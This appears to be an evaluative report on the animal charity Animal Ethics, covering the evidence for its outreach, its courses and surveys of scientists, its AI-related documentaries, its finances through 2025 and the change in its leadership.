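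The second experiment compared the full treatment with no treatment in 600 people and asked what they had eaten in the week before and the week after. Faunalytics' *Reducing Prejudice Can Lead To Dietary Changes* reports that the treated group cut its consumption of animal products by about 16% more than the control group. They ate less meat and dairy, but not fewer eggs. Speciesist attitudes also fell slightly. This is the best evidence here that attitudes and behavior can change together, but it covers only one week and relies on people's own reports. Someone who has just been told they are biased against animals may also want to report eating fewer of them.

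Leaflets did less well in a longer trial. Researchers handed out pro-vegan pamphlets on a college campus, tracked about 200,000 meals, and found no significant overall effect in the long run, although men ate slightly less poultry and fish during the same semester. The pamphlets were about animal welfare and veganism, so Animal Ethics could fairly say that its own leaflets are different, but it would then need evidence that they do better.

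All these experiments concern things that people can easily change, such as what they eat. There is some evidence about people's opinions on helping wild animals. Faunalytics' *Wild Animal Suffering* describes research in which people were at first quite willing to support unspecified steps to help. One message lowered that support by nearly 20%, while raising support for specific proposals, such as redesigning habitats or culling predators, by about 5%. Messages that emphasized participation and stewardship rather than intervention did better. So Animal Ethics may be right that people are receptive to the general idea, but their support depends heavily on the wording, and the wrong message can reduce it.

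Talking about speciesism carries a similar risk. The campaign group Animal Think Tank warns in *Why does comparing speciesism to human oppression shut people down?* that people quickly become defensive when they feel judged or told what to do. This is awkward for Animal Ethics, whose arguments draw on the analogy with racism.

It is still unknown whether any of this outreach leads people to help wild animals. None of these experiments measured whether people donated, supported a vaccination program or chose to study welfare biology. ACE's worry therefore remains most serious for outreach about wild animals, the subject that most distinguishes Animal Ethics from other animal charities.

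### Wild Animal Initiative and ACE's later grants

In 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) named Wild Animal Initiative a top charity for the first time, alongside the Albert Schweitzer Foundation, the Good Food Institute and The Humane League. Within three years of dropping Animal Ethics, ACE had given its highest recommendation to another organization working on wild animals.

This makes it hard to believe that ACE dropped Animal Ethics because of its focus on wild animal suffering. ACE had already called the area very promising in its 2017 review, although it considered progress harder there than on farmed animal suffering. It is less clear whether ACE had doubts about Animal Ethics itself or about its strategy of raising concern first. The 2020 announcement doesn't compare the two groups, and ACE's standards may have changed in the meantime.

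Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) doesn't appear to have reviewed Animal Ethics again, and its page for the 2015 review still lists November 2017 as the current version. But it has continued to fund the organization. ACE's *Past Movement Grants* lists $44,000 for Animal Ethics in April 2019 and $12,000 in 2025. For comparison, Wild Animal Initiative received $60,000 in November 2019 and $30,000 in July 2020, and ACE has since given $150,000 to a wild animal welfare program at New York University.

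Animal Ethics planned to use the 2019 grant for new website material, an online course, an outreach guide and research. The 2025 grant was for a Hindi version of its video course, according to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Announcing Our Latest Movement Grants Disbursement* (2025).

ACE also funded one of Horta's own projects through a research fund that it has since closed. According to ACE's *Surveying attitudes toward interventions reducing wild animal suffering among scientists and students*, the project aimed to find out which lines of research on wild animals would be most likely to be accepted by biologists, animal welfare scientists and students. In a later update on the 2019 grant, ACE reported that Animal Ethics had published three new web pages, updated 19 others, and started research on the welfare of animals in cities after surveying academics and students about which areas looked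 promising.

That partly addresses the 2017 complaint, because Animal Ethics was using evidence it had gathered to help choose what to work on. But it is not an example of the organization dropping or reworking a program that had not worked.

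## Languages, courses, research and artificial intelligence, 2015 to 2026

In August 2015, Horta and McKelvie told Animal Charity Evaluators that Animal Ethics had just finished an Italian version of its website and expected to complete a Portuguese one by the end of the year. Two years later the site was available in six languages: English, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, German and French. The organization hoped to add Chinese and Polish by the end of 2017, but according to *Animal Ethics (organization)* its first Chinese material came out in 2018. A Hindi site followed in September 2020, an Arabic one in 2024 and a Japanese one in 2025. The charity database GiveRadar also mentions a version in Telugu, a language of southern India, but gives no date for it.

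Horta told Morgado and Ludolf in March 2026 that the site was in 15 languages and had more than 2,000 pages and blog posts. The second figure is presumably the total across all languages, since it comes to about 133 per language and the site had 127 articles in 2017. The Wikipedia article listed 13 languages a few weeks earlier, so he may have counted differently.

Between the beginning of 2016 and the second review by Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) in November 2017, Animal Ethics' Facebook following grew from 1,500 to 85,000 in Portuguese, from 57,000 to 148,000 in Spanish, and from 70,000 to 151,000 in English. ACE took the growth in Brazil as a good sign that at least some of the translations would bring in new people. That seems right, because the Portuguese page had hardly any followers when the Portuguese site was due to open.

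But Animal Ethics was also paying for online ads, which may explain part of the growth. Follower counts don't show how many people read the articles, or whether they came for the arguments about speciesism or the videos of animal rescues. ACE gave no figures for Italian, German or French, so it is unclear whether those translations attracted an audience too.

### Courses in Brazil, India and China

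Animal Ethics also seems to do most of its teaching in Brazil. In its summary of the year, Animal Ethics (2025) reported running eight courses there with public universities, an institute for antispeciesist education, and an animal studies group at the Federal University of Uberlândia. The subjects included the foundations of animal ethics, how environmentalism differs from animal advocacy, wild animal welfare, and future suffering. Students could ask questions in live broadcasts. Animal Ethics and Effective Altruism Brazil also organized a reading group on an introductory book by Luciano Cunha, Animal Ethics' Portuguese-language spokesperson.

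All of this was free and drew more than 2,000 registrants in total. A month later, Animal Ethics called them "participants" in the eight courses in a fundraising post, *2026* (2025). The number of actual participants was probably lower, since people can easily register for a free course and not attend, and some may have registered for several. Still, someone who completes a course learns far more of the argument than someone who takes a leaflet.

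Cunha has also written a 12-volume collection on animal ethics, more than 1,000 pages long, which is free to download from a website that Animal Ethics funds. The volumes had reached 7,000 downloads in total by November 2025, an average of roughly 600 each.

In India, the organization has relied more on video. It launched an online course on wild animal suffering in 2020 and released the first part in Hindi in 2025. That part has 12 videos on the harms animals suffer in the wild and ways to help them. Staff promoted the course through talks at several Delhi University colleges and online classes with Indian animal protection groups.

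Horta spent about two weeks in China in August 2025, lecturing at Shandong University and then visiting Beijing. He told Q and Jojo that advocates everywhere, from Portugal to Mexico, think their own country is a special case. But China did seem different to him in that many activists had hardly discussed newer subjects such as invertebrates, wild animals, AI and the long-term future. He thought it would be a huge step if the Chinese government said that animal welfare was a concern, even if it did little to enforce this, partly because such a statement could influence the country's AI policy.

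The podcast hosts described the visit as an academic tour, and Horta has been a visiting researcher at Shandong, so it is safer to credit the lectures to him than to Animal Ethics.

### What scientists and students think of helping wild animals

Animal Ethics wanted academics to study how to help wild animals, so it tried to find out which projects they would accept. Horta designed a study with Daniela Waldhorn, and they invited 386 scientists. *Scientists' attitudes toward improving the welfare of animals in the wild* (Horta, 2019) reports on the study's interviews with 15 researchers: eight biologists, five veterinary scientists and two people in environmental studies.

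The interviewers asked about rescuing animals in severe weather, feeding them, controlling their populations, vaccinating them and treating them for parasites. Most of the scientists supported most of these measures, but only under certain conditions, mainly that humans had originally caused the harm and that sound research showed the help would not do more harm than good. The first condition would exclude most of the suffering that Animal Ethics is concerned about.

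The scientists suggested starting with animals in cities, or with vaccination, which people already support because it stops diseases from spreading to humans. Horta concluded that the most important obstacle was probably that biologists pay little attention to individual animals. Some interviewees misunderstood what animal welfare meant and confused helping animals with conservation, which made their answers less reliable.

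Maria Salazar, Horta and Darren Chang then conducted a larger survey for Animal Ethics' *Surveying attitudes toward helping wild animals among scientists and students* (2020). They sent 3,905 emails to scholars and received 111 completed questionnaires. Another 226 came from students whom volunteers recruited at their universities.

The questionnaire described three imaginary research projects. One would develop a vaccine against a painful disease, another would look for ways to reduce harm to animals in cities, and the last would study how to help animals survive extreme weather. The vaccine and weather projects concerned populations that were not threatened, so conservation was not a reason to support them. This is how many people agreed with each statement:

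| Research project | Scholars: it would produce useful knowledge | Scholars: colleagues would support it | Scholars: university departments would support it | Students: it would produce useful knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccination | 89% | 80% | 56% | 89% |
| Animals in cities | 92% | 85% | 62% | 93% |
| Extreme weather | 85% | 74% | 73% | 81% |

(The report's summary says support was always above 60%, but the figure for departments and vaccination was 56%.)

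These numbers look very good for Animal Ethics, but only 2.8% of the scholars replied. The researchers thought the respondents were probably more sympathetic than average, and tried to compensate by asking them what their colleagues would think. This helps only a little, because sympathetic people may overestimate how many others agree with them.

The sample was also lopsided. Latin American scholars received about a third of the emails but sent 62% of the replies, and Colombia alone accounted for almost a quarter. The 1,375 emails sent to the United States and Canada received 20 replies, so the survey provides very little evidence about North American biologists.

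Someone can also think research would be useful without wanting to intervene. However, when asked what might get in the way, respondents fairly rarely named objections to interfering with nature. For the vaccination project, these objections made up 6% of the obstacles that scholars named, while lack of funding made up 35%. So it seems at least some scientists would do this work if someone paid for it.

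Animal Ethics has funded a little research on wild animal welfare. Its *Call for grant applications* (May 2019) invited researchers with doctorates to propose a project combining ecology with wild animal welfare. The organization, which had already funded a similar project in Greece, later gave a postdoctoral grant to Meagan King at the University of Guelph in Canada. Animal Ethics said King would use records from wildlife rescue centers and other sources to study what harms animals of different species and how this varies by region, season and degree of urbanization. This is a cheap way to learn about causes of suffering that few people have studied. But rescue centers receive only the animals people find and bring in, and these are unlikely to include many of the tiny young animals on which Horta's argument about suffering in nature depends.

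### The forecast of a new field

In 2017, Animal Ethics predicted that academic research on the best ways to help wild animals would eventually become a field. It did not expect this in the next few years, but thought it could happen "before the next decade". Animal Charity Evaluators took this to mean within a decade, or by about 2027.

By 2026, scientists could reasonably call wild animal welfare science a field. *The emerging field of wild animal welfare science* (Elliott and Graham, 2026) set out the field's principles in the journal *Trends in Ecology & Evolution*. Elliott and Graham had both held senior posts at the research group Wild Animal Initiative, so they had an interest in promoting the field, but publication in a mainstream ecology journal makes their case more credible.

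*WAI is starting Phase 3 of field-building for wild animal welfare science* (2026), by a member of Wild Animal Initiative's staff, describes further progress. The group helped organize the 2025 meeting of the UK's Animal Welfare Research Network and devoted about a third of it to wild animals. The journal Integrative & Comparative Biology invited the group's researchers to edit a special issue. New York University has a wild animal welfare program, and the group expected to help launch a research center on the ecological side of the subject within six months.

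According to the same post, the field is "still almost fully dependent on WAI for funding". Most of the projects WAI has funded have yet to publish results, and few have built on one another. Wild Animal Initiative has warned that its funding is uncertain because Open Philanthropy, a large funder, is leaving the field.

Animal Ethics' forecast was specifically about research on the best ways to intervene, and there is much less of that. Many projects are still developing ways to measure welfare, for example using machine learning to assess wild fish. One project that comes closer treats wild mice for worms to see whether their welfare improves. In the comments on the post, a former staff member hoped to have rodent contraceptives ready for cost-effective, large-scale use within five to eight years. A critic replied that Wild Animal Initiative had spent seven years and many millions of dollars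 without producing a concrete intervention.

So the forecast was roughly right about a field emerging, and probably too optimistic about what the field would study by 2027.

Animal Ethics deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. It was surveying scientists and paying for research before Wild Animal Initiative began its grants program in 2021. The staff member who wrote the 2026 post had worked part-time on academic outreach at Animal Ethics before joining Wild Animal Initiative at its launch.

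Most of the money came from elsewhere, though. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Wild Animal Initiative* (2025) reports $4.7 million in grants to 72 projects since 2023, and revenue of $3.8 million in 2024, about 26 times what Animal Ethics took in that year. Animal Ethics more plausibly contributed by getting people interested in the subject early on, but nobody seems to have asked the field's researchers how they became interested in it.

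### Aquatic animals, future animals and AI

Animal Ethics has recently done more work on animals that get even less attention. In October 2025, it released *Seantience*, a short documentary directed by Xiana Castro in which scientists and philosophers discuss the evidence that aquatic animals, including invertebrates, are sentient. The film won a cinematography prize at an animal and environmental film festival. It had 10 screenings in 2025, in countries including Spain, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and China. Animal Ethics also published two accompanying reports on the science.

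Numbers are the main reason for this focus. Horta told Morgado and Ludolf that invertebrates make up more than 90% of the animals people kill for food. The figure in the published interview is 25 billion shrimp a year, probably a mistranslation of the Spanish "billones", which means trillions. People kill more than 70 billion chickens a year, so 25 billion shrimp would be far too few to support the 90% claim.

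Horta also argues for longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future should be one of our priorities. He spoke about it at Oxford in May 2023, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Oscar Horta on Animals and Longtermism* (2023). He argues, as in his book, that most of those we can affect do not exist yet, and he considers it discrimination to ignore them because of when they will live. He thinks animal advocates have been too reactive. He says they did nothing to prevent factory farming or industrial fish farming from emerging and are now making the same mistake with insect farming and AI.

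Horta's most concrete worry about AI is that it will expand animal farming. He says AI already makes much bigger farms possible, and that automation could make fish farming profitable in places where labor is now too expensive. This is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much farming would grow. AI could also make substitutes for animal products cheaper. Horta accepts that it may speed up work on cultivated meat, experiments without animals, and ways to help animals in the wild, but he still expects the harm to animals to continue and perhaps increase greatly.

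He is also concerned about what people learn from AI systems. Language models can reinforce speciesist attitudes or encourage people to question them, and he thinks future systems will very likely inherit the values of present ones. In the 2025 conversation with Q and Jojo, he warned that AI could "lock in" attitudes toward animals, but said there might still be time to prevent this.

If Horta is right, persuading a few developers now could do more for animals than decades of leaflets. But developers who can make a model less speciesist can also change it back, so the argument depends on values becoming hard to change at some point. Horta doesn't explain how or when this would happen, or why the developers would listen to animal advocates.

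Animal Ethics made a second documentary, *AI and Animals*, about these risks and how advocates can use AI. In November 2025, it promised the English version before the end of the year, but on 30 December it moved the launch to January 2026. The film seems to have been out by 14 March, when Horta referred his interviewers to it for a fuller explanation.

### Plans and money

For 2026, Animal Ethics set itself three main tasks:

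- release *AI and Animals* in several languages and hold 30 screenings and talks
- translate *Seantience* into Chinese and Portuguese and hold at least 20 more screenings and talks
- make a documentary about helping wild animals, in English and Spanish, and publish at least two technical reports on the subject

There is no public record yet of whether it did these things, apart from releasing the AI film. As of 30 November 2026, the latest annual summary on its website was for 2025.

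The plans were ambitious for the money available. These figures come from Animal Ethics' tax filings, as collected by Grantable. The financial years appear to end in August.

| Filing year | Revenue | Expenses | Total assets at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | $129,225 | $189,305 | $90,637 |
| 2021 | $126,006 | $113,282 | $115,510 |
| 2022 | $236,590 | $142,720 | $174,282 |
| 2023 | $177,546 | $219,155 | $165,857 |
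| 2024 | $147,844 | $141,864 | $229,937 |
| 2025 | $170,491 | $203,494 | $38,834 |

Animal Ethics is now two or three times as large as in 2017, when it expected to spend $62,000, but its revenue has not grown steadily. Its expenses in 2025 included a $60,000 grant to the Center for Reducing Suffering to fund books, articles and interviews promoting concern for all sentient beings. Without that grant, Animal Ethics would have had a surplus of about $27,000.

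The organization spent $33,000 more than it took in during 2025, which explains only part of the $191,000 fall in its assets. Some of its earlier assets may have been money it owed to others, which counts toward total assets. The remaining $38,834 would cover only about ten weeks of spending at the 2025 rate.

Animal Ethics said in a funding request that it would use some of the donations and part of its reserves to find more donors and other sources of income. A supporter offered to match up to $30,000 in donations until 7 January 2026.

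### Who runs Animal Ethics now

Animal Ethics' *About us* page on 30 November 2026 lists four board members: McKelvie, Dorado, Olaia Freiría and Luciano Cunha. Freiría and Sara Lago are the executive coordinators. Cunha is responsible for much of the written material and outreach. The organization's spokespeople are Cunha in Portuguese, Aditya S.K. in English and Hindi, and Freiría in Spanish.

All four board members also have staff roles, so the overlap between board and staff that somewhat concerned ACE in 2017 is now complete.

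Horta is not on the page, either as a board member or as staff. According to Grantable, he was president on every tax filing from 2020 to 2024. The 2025 filing, which the tax authorities received on 14 January 2026, names Freiría as president, Cunha as vice president and McKelvie as secretary. Since the 2024 filing covers the year to August 2024, Freiría most likely took over between September 2024 and mid-January 2026.

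GiveRadar still listed Horta as president and Dorado as vice president in May 2026. This is almost certainly out of date, because GiveRadar takes its revenue figure from the 2025 filing but its list of officers from earlier ones.

By the end of November, Horta had no listed position at Animal Ethics, which he co-founded. The organization has not publicly explained the change. He may still help informally, and he discussed its work with interviewers as recently as March 2026.
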